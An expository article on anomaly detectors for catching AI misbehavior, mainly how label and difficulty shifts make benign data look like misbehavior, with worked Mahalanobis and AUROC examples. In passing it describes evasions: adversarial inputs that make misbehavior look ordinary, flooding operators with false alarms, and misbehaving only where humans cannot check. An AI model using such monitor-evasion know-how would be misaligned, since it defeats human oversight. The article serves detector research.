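# Label shift and difficulty shift mistaken for misbehavior in anomaly detection benchmarks

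## How an anomaly detector is fitted, calibrated and scored

Anomaly detection is the search for observations that differ sharply from the rest of a data set. Banks use it to catch fraud, and network operators to catch intruders. AI safety researchers apply it to AI systems. They fit a detector to *trusted data*, examples on which they assume the model behaves as intended, and the detector flags later examples that differ from these.

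Later examples can also differ for harmless reasons. The mix of correct answers may change, which is *label shift*, or the questions may get harder, which is *difficulty shift*, while the model still does what its developers want. Both are kinds of *benign shift*, a difference between trusted data and normal deployment data that involves no misbehavior. A benign shift can set off false alarms or hide real misbehavior, and in a benchmark it can change what a good result means.

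### Why look for deviation at all

An engineer with a few thousand labeled examples of the relevant misbehavior could train an ordinary classifier instead of an anomaly detector. Nobody has such examples for the failures that worry safety researchers most. A model that behaves well throughout training and acts against its developers only when it expects to succeed leaves no earlier examples of the act to learn from. Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) note in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* that nobody can reliably obtain models that reason deceptively of their own accord, even for research. Researchers mostly use stand-ins, such as models with a *backdoor*, a planted trigger that switches on behavior chosen by an attacker. Stand-ins come with labels, so researchers can use them to test a detector. Training a classifier on those labels is riskier because it may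 learn to recognize little beyond that particular stand-in.

The detector therefore has to be fitted on examples of good behavior alone. Statisticians call this one-class classification: all the training examples come from one class, and the method must decide whether a new example belongs to it. In *On the evaluation of outlier detection and one-class classification*, Marques, Swersky and colleagues (2023) rate it as generally easier than finding outliers in wholly unlabeled data, because no outliers contaminate the fit. They also cite Hawkins's classic definition of an outlier as an observation so deviant that one suspects it was "generated by a different mechanism."

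### The task

In *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection*, Erik Jenner and colleagues define the task for AI systems in terms of a model, a distribution of trusted inputs and a distribution of untrusted inputs. The model's behavior on trusted inputs is assumed to be normal. The untrusted inputs include both normal and anomalous examples, which the detector has to tell apart. The detector may be fitted with or without some untrusted inputs, but never with labels showing which of them are anomalous. The trusted inputs don't have to resemble the normal untrusted ones. Jenner and colleagues list the shift between the two among the properties that may make one detection problem harder than another, and call for research into which of these properties matter most.

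The word "mechanistic" goes back to Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on the theory of AI alignment. His *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022) uses the example of a diamond in a vault. Cameras watch the diamond, and a model predicts what they will show. On the trusted data, the diamond appears on camera because it is in the vault. On a new input, a robber has swapped in a fake, and the model predicts the same picture for a different reason. Christiano proposes to find the normal reason for the model's output on trusted data, then check whether that reason also explains its output on each new input.

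Let $f(x)$ be a number the model produces on input $x$, with average $\mathbb{E}[f]$ over the trusted data. For a new input $x^*$, we ask how much of the deviation $f(x^*) - \mathbb{E}[f]$ comes from whatever makes $f$ vary on trusted data, and how much comes from something new. Hawkins's "different mechanism" was a mechanism in the world that produced the data, but here it is inside the model. As ARC points out, a model can handle a strange input in its usual way or an innocuous input anomalously.

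An ideal detector would ignore benign shift, such as a hard question that the model answers honestly by its usual method, because the input is unusual but the mechanism is normal. But researchers have no generally accepted formal definition of an anomalous mechanism, as Jenner and colleagues acknowledge, so practical detectors rely on statistics. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) hypothesize that anomalous examples produce network behavior that is a statistical outlier relative to normal network behavior. This assumption can fail if a model's internals look odd while it behaves well, or if they look ordinary while it misbehaves. Lyons Keenan and colleagues stress that an adversary can craft inputs to cause the second kind of failure.

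### From activations to a score

As a language model processes a prompt, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers, the *activations*. One layer's activations at the last word of the prompt form a single point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Run the model on all the trusted examples and the result is a cloud of such points. The standard detector summarizes the cloud by its mean $\mu$ and its covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how much each coordinate varies and which coordinates vary together. The anomaly score of a new point $x$ is then its *Mahalanobis distance* from the cloud:

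$$d(x) = \sqrt{(x-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (x-\mu)}$$

In one dimension, this is the number of standard deviations between $x$ and the mean. In more dimensions, the matrix $\Sigma^{-1}$ shrinks deviations along directions in which the trusted data vary a lot and stretches them where the data hardly vary.

Suppose that a layer has only two coordinates. On trusted data both have mean 0 and variance 1, and they tend to rise and fall together, with covariance 0.8. Then

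$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.8 \\ 0.8 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Sigma^{-1} = \frac{1}{0.36}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -0.8 \\ -0.8 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The points $(2, 2)$ and $(2, -2)$ both lie at a Euclidean distance of 2.83 from the mean. For $(2, 2)$, the squared Mahalanobis distance is $(4 - 6.4 + 4)/0.36 = 4.44$, so $d = 2.11$. For $(2, -2)$, the middle term changes sign, so the squared distance is $(4 + 6.4 + 4)/0.36 = 40$ and $d = 6.32$. If the trusted data are Gaussian (bell-shaped in every direction), about 11% of trusted examples lie at least as far out as $(2, 2)$, and about two in a billion lie at least as far out as $(2, -2)$. The second point is clearly unlike the trusted data, but its distance can't be used to determine why.

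For a Gaussian distribution, a large distance is equivalent to a low probability density, so this is what Marques and colleagues class as a density method, which estimates the density of the normal class and then applies a cutoff. They warn that such a method can be badly biased when the data do not follow the assumed shape, and activations may well not follow it. For example, if a model's activations form one clump for "yes" questions and another for "no" questions, a single mean falls in the empty space between them. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018) uses a separate mean for each class. Its score for each layer depends on the distance to the nearest class mean, and the final score is a weighted combination of the layer scores.

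The choice of scoring rule may matter less than one would expect. Johnston and colleagues compared the Mahalanobis distance with the local outlier factor, which measures how isolated a point is relative to its nearest neighbors. The performance of the two correlated at 0.97 across question sets and layers, so the Mahalanobis distance is a fair stand-in for other detectors that work on activations. Lyons Keenan and colleagues use the model's loss instead of its activations, but they still rely on a trusted set to define what is normal. They slightly perturb the model's weights many times and measure how strongly its loss on a test input correlates with its loss on trusted examples. A weak correlation counts as a sign of an anomaly.

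### Thresholds, false alarms and AUROC

The detector raises an alarm when an example's score exceeds a *threshold*. Calibration usually means holding back some trusted examples from the fit, scoring them, and setting the threshold so that a tolerable share of them, say 5%, score above it. Reusing the examples from the fit would make the threshold too low, because the mean and covariance were fitted to them. In the two-coordinate case with a Gaussian cloud, the 5% threshold is 2.45.

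The *false-alarm rate* is the share of normal examples that score above the threshold, and the *detection rate* is the share of anomalous examples that do. For example, a test set might have three normal examples that score 1.2, 1.9 and 2.6, and three anomalous ones that score 2.3, 3.4 and 4.1.

| Threshold | False-alarm rate | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| 2.45 | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
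| 2.0 | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| 1.5 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

At a threshold of 2.45, the false-alarm rate is one in three, although the threshold was calibrated for one in twenty. With only three examples this could easily be luck, since a 5% rate would produce at least one false alarm about one time in seven. The same result across three thousand examples could not be luck. It would mean that the normal test examples come from a different distribution than the trusted ones, so the 5% rate never applied to them.

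Researchers who compare detectors usually want a metric that does not depend on the threshold. The common choice is the *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate as the threshold moves. *The meaning and use of the area under a receiver operating characteristic* (1982), a radiology paper, shows that this area equals the probability that a randomly chosen diseased patient gets a more suspicious rating than a randomly chosen healthy one. For a detector, it is the probability that a randomly chosen anomalous example scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one. If three anomalous examples score 2.3, 3.4 and 4.1, and three normal examples score 1.2, 1.9 and 2.6, the anomalous example scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, all except 2.3 and 2.6. The AUROC is therefore 8/9, or about 0.89. Random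 scores would give 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

The AUROC compares the scores of two groups of test examples, and whoever builds the benchmark decides what goes into each group. The trusted data affect the AUROC only by shaping those scores.

### Online and offline detectors

The detectors described so far are *online*. They are built using only trusted data, and they score each new example independently. An *offline* detector also uses the unlabeled test data. In the *MAD research update* from EleutherAI, a nonprofit AI research group, an offline detector is given both sets of examples and the set each example belongs to, but no labels for the anomalies.

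A simple offline method fits one Gaussian to the trusted data and another to the test data, then flags the examples that the test Gaussian fits much better. If the model misbehaves in the same way hundreds of times, those examples pull the test Gaussian toward them and become easier to pick out. EleutherAI cautions that this advantage may disappear if every anomaly is of a new kind. The test Gaussian also reflects every harmless difference between the two sets. Johnston and colleagues consider offline detection suited to a developer who is content to collect bad episodes and reduce their number over time, and online detection suited to cases where the first occurrence must be caught.

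### Quirky models

Much of the evidence on benign shift comes from one family of test models. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (2023), Mallen, Brumley and colleagues fine-tuned language models on twelve sets of two-answer questions to answer correctly when the prompt contains the name "Alice" and to follow a faulty rule when it contains "Bob." For example, when asked whether a city is in the Northern Hemisphere, the model in Bob's context answers according to whether the city is east of Greenwich. This rule gives the wrong answer for Chicago and the right one for Rome, but both examples count as anomalous. Each set also has a measure of difficulty, such as the size of the smaller number in an addition problem. The easiest quarter of the questions are "easy" and the hardest quarter are "hard." The trusted data are Alice's easy examples, and the detector must distinguish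 Bob's hard examples from Alice's.

The gap in difficulty is deliberate. People can vouch for a model's answers only where they can check them, so in practice the trusted data may well be easy while the questions that matter are hard. Mallen and colleagues report high AUROCs under these conditions, but note in a footnote that it may be difficult to choose a threshold when a detector fitted on easy questions has to pass honest answers to hard ones. EleutherAI saw the shift when it plotted activations from a middle layer for a set of questions about city populations. Anomalous examples stood apart from normal ones in one direction, and normal test examples stood apart from the trusted data in another. A Mahalanobis distance combines the deviations in all directions into one number, so if normal deployment data also differ from the trusted data, a high number does not by itself show that an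 example is anomalous.

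## Benign shift and misbehavior: why the data alone cannot tell them apart

A better distance measure would not fully remove this ambiguity, because part of it lies in the data. Identifying that part requires precise terms for how deployment data can differ from the trusted data.

### The standard kinds of shift

Let $x$ be an input, such as a question, and $y$ its class, such as the correct answer. The joint distribution $p(x, y)$ gives the frequency of each pair, and it factors in two ways:

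$$p(x, y) = p(x)\,p(y \mid x) = p(y)\,p(x \mid y)$$

*Dataset shift*, a term from Quiñonero-Candela and others' *Dataset shift in machine learning* (2009), means that the joint distribution of inputs and labels differs between training and use. The main kinds are named after the factor that changes.

| Kind | What changes | What stays fixed | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | $p(x)$ | $p(y \mid x)$ | Users ask for sums of larger numbers |
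| Label shift | $p(y)$ | $p(x \mid y)$ | More of the statements to be judged are true |
| Concept shift | $p(y \mid x)$ | $p(x)$ | An election changes the answer to "Who is the prime minister?" |

In *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012) found contradictory published definitions of covariate shift, some holding $p(y \mid x)$ fixed and one requiring it to change. Their definitions follow Amos Storkey's opening chapter in the 2009 book, which ties each kind of shift to a direction of causation. Covariate shift belongs to problems where the input determines the class, as a cardholder's behavior determines whether there is fraud. Label shift, which they call prior probability shift, belongs to problems where the class produces the input, as a disease produces symptoms. They considered the problem impossible to solve at the time if both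 factors of the joint distribution change at once.

The causal direction affects which conditional distribution we can expect to stay fixed. Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012), in *On Causal and Anticausal Learning*, assume that the process turning a cause into its effect carries no information about how often each cause occurs. If inputs cause classes, a change in the inputs then gives no reason to expect a change in $p(y \mid x)$. In handwriting, the class causes the input, because a person's intention to write a 7 produces the image. If sevens become more common, each seven still looks as it did before, so $p(x \mid y)$ stays fixed but $p(y \mid x)$ changes.

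An example from Moreno-Torres and colleagues shows the size of the effect. Two classes have bell-shaped distributions of equal width, centered at −2 and 2. Both are equally dense at $x = 0$, so the probability that a point there belongs to the class centered at 2 is 50% when the classes are equally common and 70% when that class makes up 70% of the data, even though neither distribution has changed.

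Question sets for language models fit this scheme less well. The correct answer to an addition problem follows from the problem, so $p(y \mid x)$ is always 0 or 1. If a test set contains a larger share of true equations, drawn from the same pool as before, the change satisfies the formulas for both label shift and covariate shift. A difficulty shift normally satisfies only the formula for covariate shift, because the questions within each answer class get harder. Tasche (2023) notes in *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* that even in ordinary classification, unlabeled test data cannot show whether label shift or covariate shift has occurred.

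The three names describe questions and correct answers, whereas misbehavior concerns what the model does. Suppose an attacker starts adding a backdoor trigger to prompts. The inputs have changed but the correct answers have not, so this is covariate shift, just as it would be if users began writing longer prompts. Even a perfect detector of covariate shift could therefore not tell us whether anything was wrong.

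### Deployment data as a mixture

To bring misbehavior in, we give each example a second label, normal or anomalous. The trusted data follow a distribution $p_0$ of normal examples. Deployment data follow

$$q(x) = (1-\pi)\,\tilde{p}_0(x) + \pi\,p_1(x)$$

Here $\pi$ is the *anomaly prevalence*, the share of examples on which the model misbehaves. The anomalous examples have distribution $p_1$, and the normal deployment examples have distribution $\tilde{p}_0$. Benign shift means that $\tilde{p}_0$ differs from $p_0$. A designer can sample from $p_0$ and $q$ but does not know $\tilde{p}_0$, $p_1$ or $\pi$.

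Blanchard, Lee and Scott (2010), in *Semi-Supervised Novelty Detection*, studied the case without benign shift. The ratio of deployment density to trusted density is then

$$\frac{q(x)}{p_0(x)} = (1-\pi) + \pi\,\frac{p_1(x)}{p_0(x)}$$

This increases with $p_1(x)/p_0(x)$, the score that best separates anomalous from normal examples. So a classifier trained only to tell deployment examples from trusted ones also learns to rank examples by how likely they are to be anomalous, whatever the anomalies look like and without any anomaly labels. This is a strong argument for offline detection. With benign shift, however, the first term becomes $(1-\pi)\,\tilde{p}_0(x)/p_0(x)$, which varies with $x$, so the classifier also gives high scores to normal examples that have become more common.

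*Combine and Conquer* (Dadalto, Alberge and colleagues, 2024), a paper on data drift, uses a similar-looking formula. It defines the test distribution as $(1-\beta)$ times the training distribution plus $\beta$ times another distribution, which can be shifted data of any kind. This $\beta$ is not an anomaly prevalence, because a value of 0.3 might mean that the model misbehaves on 30% of examples or only that 30% of the questions come from a new source.

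### Two explanations of the same data

Suppose that a detector sorts each example's activations into one of three regions, A, B and C. Region C is where the model's activations usually lie on hard questions. Out of 1,000 trusted examples, 100 fall in C, and out of 1,000 deployment examples, 280 do. Perhaps users have begun to ask more hard questions, which the model answers as intended:

| Region | Trusted | Deployment, normal | Deployment, anomalous | Deployment, total |
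|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 600 | 480 | 0 | 480 |
| B | 300 | 240 | 0 | 240 |
| C | 100 | 280 | 0 | 280 |

Or perhaps users ask the same questions as ever, and the model misbehaves on one example in five, each time with activations in C:

| Region | Trusted | Deployment, normal | Deployment, anomalous | Deployment, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 600 | 480 | 0 | 480 |
| B | 300 | 240 | 0 | 240 |
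| C | 100 | 80 | 200 | 280 |

A detector that flags region C raises 280 alarms either way. If the shift is benign, all of them are false, and the false-alarm rate is 28% instead of the 10% measured on trusted data. If the model is misbehaving, 200 of the alarms are correct, the false-alarm rate is 80 in 800, the same 10% as on trusted data, and the AUROC is 0.95.

The density ratio does not distinguish the two cases either. In region C it is 2.8 in both, under benign shift because $\tilde{p}_0/p_0 = 2.8$ and under misbehavior because $0.8 + 0.2 \times 10 = 2.8$.

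The general argument goes like this:

1. The detector works only from trusted data and unlabeled deployment inputs, including anything computed from them.
2. Some deployment distributions fit both benign shift without misbehavior and misbehavior without benign shift.
3. A score computed from the same data is the same number under both explanations. Without a further assumption, then, no score can be high when the model misbehaves and low when the shift is benign.

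More data would not help us tell benign shift from misbehavior. Tasche notes that even if we knew the distributions of the labeled training data and the unlabeled test inputs perfectly, we could not tell apart joint distributions of inputs and labels that imply the same distribution of inputs. In our case, the hidden label is whether the model misbehaved.

This does not show that anomaly detectors fail, because a detector that flags C is excellent if the second table is true. But the counts are not enough to determine whether that table is true.

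If benign shift can be ruled out, the counts give a lower bound on $\pi$. *Mixture Proportion Estimation Beyond Irreducibility* (2023) restates a result of Blanchard and colleagues that the largest possible share of deployment data distributed like the trusted examples equals the smallest density ratio. The ratios for A, B and C are 0.8, 0.8 and 2.8, so at most 80% of the deployment data can be normal, and $\pi$ is at least 20%.

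The counts set no upper limit on $\pi$, since some of the examples in A and B might be misbehavior that looks ordinary. For continuous data, Blanchard and colleagues prove that no informative upper confidence bound on $\pi$ can hold for every distribution, so one can never be sure that there are no anomalies, although one can find evidence of them. If benign shift is possible, the lower limit on $\pi$ falls to zero and is uninformative too. Their test for the presence of anomalies amounts to checking whether the trusted and deployment distributions differ, so with enough data it would report anomalies in both tables.

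### What a designer can add

Looking inside the model does not refute the first premise, because a fixed model's activations on a prompt are a function of the prompt and so are already among the things a detector can compute. Activations may still be useful, since they might split region C into two clumps, one containing hard questions and the other something else. Somebody then has to decide whether the second clump is misbehavior or another kind of hard question. In his proposal, Christiano makes this decision by assuming that a new reason behind an output marks an anomaly.

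Human review adds new evidence. Suppose reviewers check five random deployment examples from C. All five will be normal if the first table is true, but the chance of that is only about $(80/280)^5$, or 0.2%, if the second is true. Five checks would therefore almost always distinguish the two tables, provided the reviewers can recognize misbehavior. They may not be able to on questions that are too hard for them to check, and those questions are a large part of the reason for building such detectors.

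Another response is to restrict which shifts can occur, so that the second premise fails. Suppose half of the trusted questions have the answer "yes" and half "no." The "yes" questions fall 80% in A, 15% in B and 5% in C, and the "no" questions 40%, 45% and 15%. The designer assumes that these within-class distributions are stable and only the mix of answers can change. Reweighting could then correct for the change. Under this assumption, region C cannot hold more than 15% of normal examples, even if every answer is "no," so the observed 28% must include something else. The two classes can account for at most 80% of the deployment data, a maximum reached when they are equal in number, so at least 20% is new.

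But new examples are not necessarily anomalous. If users are asking harder questions, the "yes" and "no" questions have themselves changed, and the stability assumption is false. A designer who relied on it would conclude that the model misbehaves on at least a fifth of the examples when it misbehaves on none.

Even where the assumption holds, it gives only a minimum for the share of novel examples. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Semiparametric Learning from Open-Set Label Shift Data*, study test data in which known classes change in frequency and a novel class appears. They show that moving part of the known classes into the novel class always gives the same test data. For instance, if 80% of examples are known and 20% are novel, reassigning half of the known ones gives 40% known and 60% novel.

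They group the existing remedies by what each assumes:

- Some methods take the class proportions as known. In Liu and colleagues' simulations, wrong proportions could severely degrade classification.
- Others require some degree of separation between the novel class and the known ones, a condition that many common distributions, including the normal distribution, do not satisfy.
- A weaker condition, *irreducibility*, requires in the two-class case only that the novel distribution contain no hidden share of the known one.

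Liu and colleagues' own method allows the classes to overlap, but assumes that the log density ratio between any two classes is linear in a chosen set of features. In their problem setup, all of these approaches assume that the distribution within each known class stays fixed, so none of them protects against a difficulty shift.

Irreducibility seems the easiest of these to accept. According to *Class Proportion Estimation with Application to Multiclass Anomaly Rejection* (2013), it holds whenever some kinds of normal example never occur among the anomalies. It also holds for two bell curves with different means, as long as the curve for normal examples is at least as wide as the curve for anomalies. It fails if a model misbehaves on a random tenth of ordinary questions and the detector has access only to the questions, because the anomalous questions then have the same distribution as the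 normal ones.

A designer also generally cannot check the condition, because, as Kanamori, Hirose and Yamamoto (2026) explain in *Identifiability and Estimation for Unlabeled Finite Mixtures under Marginal Independence*, it concerns a component that nobody observes. Their alternative uses several unlabeled mixtures of the same components in different proportions, and assumes that within each component some pair of measurements is statistically independent. Held-out data can at least provide evidence against this assumption for a given candidate component. Logs from several groups of users might supply the mixtures, but only if the groups differ solely in their proportions of the components.

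A designer may also know that certain differences don't matter. In *Anomaly Detection under Distribution Shift*, Cao, Zhu and Pang (2023) work with images whose lighting, background or style changes between training and use. They train a detector to produce nearly the same features for a normal image and altered copies of it. They removed shearing and shifting from a standard set of alterations because these might turn a normal image into an anomalous one. They made that choice themselves, since the training data contain no anomalies to guide it. Their method beat earlier detectors by more than 10% in AUROC on shifted images.

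A detector for a language model might safely ignore a question's topic or correct answer, but ignoring its difficulty is riskier. A detector that ignores whatever distinguishes region C raises no false alarms about hard questions, but if the second table is correct, it also misses all 200 anomalies. A model that misbehaved mainly where people cannot check its work would produce a pattern like the one in the second table.

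Whether a shift is irrelevant also depends on who is monitoring it. *Sequential changepoint detection in classification data under label shift* (Evans and G'Sell, 2021) describes a classifier that helps diagnose dengue, a mosquito-borne disease. In an outbreak, more patients have dengue but its symptoms stay the same, so this is label shift. The classifier needs an update but has not malfunctioned. Public health officials still want an alarm as quickly as possible.

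### Lower accuracy is not the same as misbehavior

Researchers who monitor deployed models often care about a different distinction, between shifts that lower accuracy and shifts that don't. In *When to Trust a PFN*, Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026) call the first kind harmful and the second benign, and note that tests ignoring labels can raise false alarms on benign ones. Dadalto and colleagues similarly separate detrimental shifts from harmless ones, such as mild image corruption that doesn't reduce a classifier's performance.

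In misbehavior detection, "benign" covers more than shifts that leave accuracy intact. If the questions get harder and the model makes more honest mistakes, the shift is harmful by the accuracy standard but still benign, because the model has not misbehaved. The quirky models can also misbehave and still answer correctly, since Bob's faulty hemisphere rule happens to be right about Rome.

| | Accuracy holds | Accuracy falls |
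|---|---|---|
| No misbehavior | More "yes" questions, answered equally well | Harder questions, with more honest mistakes |
| Misbehavior | Bob's rule applied to Rome | Bob's rule applied to Chicago |

If every deployment question were about a city like Rome, accuracy would be perfect, but every Bob example would still be anomalous. Measuring accuracy could not detect these anomalies, even if all the correct answers were available.

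A detector that looks at mechanisms instead of accuracy handles the Rome case but has trouble with others. Suppose a model recalls sums of small numbers from memory and works out large sums digit by digit, and the trusted data contain only small sums. On a large sum, the model uses a mechanism that was never active on the trusted data, so a detector of new mechanisms should flag it. Yet the model is doing what its developers want, and answering from memory would have been worse. Adding large sums to the trusted data would fix this, but only because people can check them, and it would be harder to do the same for open research questions.

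A model can also misbehave without any new mechanism to detect. Consider a model that simply agrees with the user. If the users in the trusted data are always right, its answers there are correct. When a later user is wrong, the same mechanism produces a false answer.

Whether a response counts as misbehavior sometimes depends on what the developer wanted. Suppose a model gives a plausible guess to a question it cannot answer. This is normal behavior if the developer wants a best guess every time, but misbehavior if the developer wants the model to admit ignorance, even if the prompt, activations and answer are the same in both cases.

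## Label shift: when the mix of correct answers changes

Label shift is the easiest benign shift to analyze because the distribution of examples within each class stays the same. Evans and G'Sell point out that a classifier's predictions then also keep the same distribution within each class. The same is true of an anomaly score if the model and the detector stay fixed, since the score is also a function of the input.

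### The false-alarm rate is a weighted average

Let $r_y$ be the false-alarm rate among normal examples whose correct answer is $y$, and let $q(y)$ be the share of normal deployment examples with that answer. The overall false-alarm rate is

$$\text{FAR} = \sum_y q(y)\,r_y$$

Label shift changes $q(y)$ but not $r_y$. Suppose a detector flags 1% of normal examples with the answer "true" and 9% of those with the answer "false." On balanced data, the overall rate is 0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 9% = 5%. If 99% of the answers are "false," the rate rises to 0.01 × 1% + 0.99 × 9% = 8.92%, although the model, the detector and the pools of questions have not changed. The opposite shift, to 99% "true," lowers the rate to 1.08%.

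With two possible answers, the change in the overall rate equals the change in the share of "false" answers times the difference between the two class rates. Here, that is 0.49 × 8 = 3.92 percentage points. If the class rates are equal, even a complete reversal of the mix doesn't change the overall rate. Whatever the mix, the overall rate stays between the lowest and highest class rates.

Calibration alone won't reveal the problem. Held-out trusted examples have the same even mix as the rest of the trusted data, so checking against them gives the same 5%. In *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, Han, Qu and colleagues (2026) warn that in a related setting, averaging over common and easy classes can hide repeated failures on rare or difficult ones.

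The extra alarms can also pass for misbehavior. Guan and Tibshirani (2019), in *Prediction and outlier detection in classification problems*, describe test data as a mixture of the known classes, in new proportions, plus a class of outliers. In the notation used here, with anomaly prevalence $\pi$ and detection rate $D$, the share of all examples that raise an alarm is

$$(1-\pi)\sum_y q(y)\,r_y + \pi D$$

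If a developer expects 5% false alarms, sees alarms on 8.92% of examples, and assumes that the detector catches every anomaly, they would calculate that the model misbehaves about 4% of the time, even though it never does in the example. To calculate the rate correctly, they need to estimate the new class frequencies.

### Where unequal class rates come from: an illustration

The formula takes the class rates as given. A small invented example shows how a Mahalanobis detector can produce very unequal class rates, and why label shift can worsen the ranking of examples as well as the false-alarm rate.

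Suppose that a model's activations have just two coordinates. The first, the truth axis, is centered at +1 when the model answers "true" and at −1 when it answers "false." The second is centered at 0 on normal examples and at 1 on anomalous ones. Both have random noise with a standard deviation of 0.3. Something like the truth axis exists in real models. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) reports that probing studies have found linear subspaces that separate true from false statements. It proposes that these subspaces arise because factual statements tend to occur near other factual statements, so a model that tracks truth can predict text better.

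The trusted data contain only normal examples, a share $p$ of which are "true." On the truth axis their mean is $2p-1$ and their variance is

$$4p(1-p) + 0.3^2$$

The first term comes from the gap between the two answers. It is 1 when the answers are balanced, but only 0.04 when 99% of them are "true," so the standard deviation falls from 1.04 to 0.36. The Mahalanobis distance weights the truth axis by the inverse of its variance, so that weight grows more than eightfold. Because the detector was fitted to answers that varied little, it scores any variation as anomalous.

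The table gives the distance from the trusted mean to the center of each group of examples, in Mahalanobis units.

| Share of trusted answers that are "true" | Normal "true" | Normal "false" | Anomalous "true" | Anomalous "false" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.96 | 0.96 | 3.47 | 3.47 |
| 90% | 0.30 | 2.68 | 3.35 | 4.28 |
| 99% | 0.06 | 5.50 | 3.33 | 6.43 |

Once about 94% of the trusted answers are "true," a typical normal "false" example lies farther out than a typical anomalous "true" one. At 99%, the distances are 5.5 for the normal example and 3.3 for the anomalous one.

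**False alarms on normal data.** When 99% of the trusted data has the answer "true," a threshold calibrated for 5% false alarms is about 2.35. It flags 4% of the normal "true" examples and practically all of the normal "false" ones. The overall rate on the trusted data is still about 5%, because "false" examples make up only 1% of it (0.99 × 4% + 0.01 × 100%). If every deployment answer is "false," the detector flags nearly every normal example. With balanced trusted data, the two answers are symmetric and have the same false-alarm rate, so no label shift could change the overall rate.

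**A weaker ranking.** Label shift can lower the AUROC even when *all* the test answers are "false," which puts normal and anomalous examples equally far out on the truth axis. The AUROC is about 0.98 with balanced trusted data, but about 0.77 when 99% of the trusted data is "true." In both cases, misbehavior moves a point 3.33 units at right angles to the truth axis. With balanced data, the point starts at a distance of 0.96, and the move adds 2.5 to its total distance. With 99% "true" data, it starts at 5.5, and the same move adds only 0.9, which is hardly more than the scatter that noise on the truth axis produces (about 0.8).

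Now suppose that the correct answers are all "false" and that the model answers "true" when it misbehaves. Normal examples score around 5.5 and anomalous ones around 3.3, so the detector ranks the normal example as more anomalous in most pairs, and the AUROC is about 0.05. Flipping the sign of the scores would raise the AUROC to 0.95, but a developer without labeled anomalies would have no way to know that the sign needs flipping. With balanced trusted data, the AUROC in this case would again be 0.98.

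Shifts this large occur in practice. Johnston and colleagues found two question sets in which nearly all the easy questions had the answer "true" and nearly all the hard ones "false."

Whether a real model behaves like the weakened or the reversed case depends partly on the layer. Mallen and colleagues trained linear probes to read answers from a quirky model's activations. In the middle layers, these probes usually kept to the correct answer even when the model's output was wrong. A misbehaving example would therefore stay on the "false" side in those layers regardless of the model's output, as in the weakened case. In later layers, the probes generalized less predictably. Their anomaly detector may be especially sensitive to changes in the answers, because it fits its Gaussian to the outputs of such probes at every layer instead of directly to the activations, which makes each of its coordinates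 roughly a truth axis.

A detector with a separate mean for each answer, and a covariance that includes only the noise, would avoid this problem. Its AUROC would be about 0.97 in all of these cases, provided the trusted data contain enough examples of each answer to estimate the means. However, *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?* (2020) reports that a version of the score without class information was competitive with the class-based original in most of its tests, which used image classifiers. Based on the illustration, the version without class information should fail when the trusted data have a lopsided mix of classes and the test data have a different mix.

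### Unequal rates in image classifiers

The best direct measurements of false-alarm rates by class come from image recognition. *Class-wise Thresholding for Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Guarrera, Jin and colleagues, 2021) studies detectors that should flag any image belonging to none of a classifier's classes. One of these, the max-logit detector, flags an image as unfamiliar when the classifier's highest raw class score is low. The paper sets a single threshold for a 5% false-alarm rate and measures the rate in each class. It reports the share of normal images that pass, which the table converts into false-alarm rates for the max-logit detector. The table's last column gives the result with a separate threshold for each class.

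| Image set | Classes | Class rates, one threshold | Class rates, separate thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (everyday objects) | 10 | 2.5% to 8.8% | 5.0% to 5.1% |
| German traffic signs | 43 | 0% to 24.1% | 5.0% to 6.7% |
| CIFAR-100 (everyday objects) | 100 | 0% to 16.2% | 5.0% to 6.1% |
| ImageNet (a large photo collection) | 1,000 | 0% to 27.1% | 5.1% to 10.0% |

Other detectors did worse. A one-class support vector machine, which learns a boundary around the normal data, flagged 99.2% of the normal images in one traffic-sign class and none in another. That detector would be useless on a road with many signs of the first class, even though its average false-alarm rate matched the target.

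To measure how label shift affects the overall false alarm rate, Guarrera and colleagues drew calibration and test data from CIFAR-10 with random class mixes, set the threshold on the calibration data and counted false alarms on the test data. Over many thousands of repetitions, the rates scattered around the 5% target, and the scatter grew as the two mixes became more different. They put the typical deviation at about one percentage point.

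This effect looks mild because the simulation uses random mixes of ten classes, which rarely concentrate on one class, so high and low class rates largely cancel. The class rates on CIFAR-10 have a standard deviation of 1.89 points. For a fixed threshold, a uniformly random mix of the ten classes reduces this by a factor of $\sqrt{11}$, to 0.57 points. A set of yes-or-no questions has only two classes, so if its answers flip from nearly all "yes" to nearly all "no," the overall rate moves almost the full distance from one class rate to the other.

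Guarrera and colleagues also suggest that an attacker who knows which classes cause the most false alarms could submit many harmless examples from them. Operators swamped with alarms may then make the detector less sensitive, letting real anomalies through.

The same pattern appears in medical images, with a detector closer to the one in the illustration. *Toxicity Assessment in Preclinical Histopathology via Class-Aware Mahalanobis Distance* (2026) describes a system that examines tissue for signs of drug toxicity. A single threshold that accepted 99% of all the scores rejected almost no healthy tissue, but a significant fraction of the abnormal tissue types among the system's known classes.

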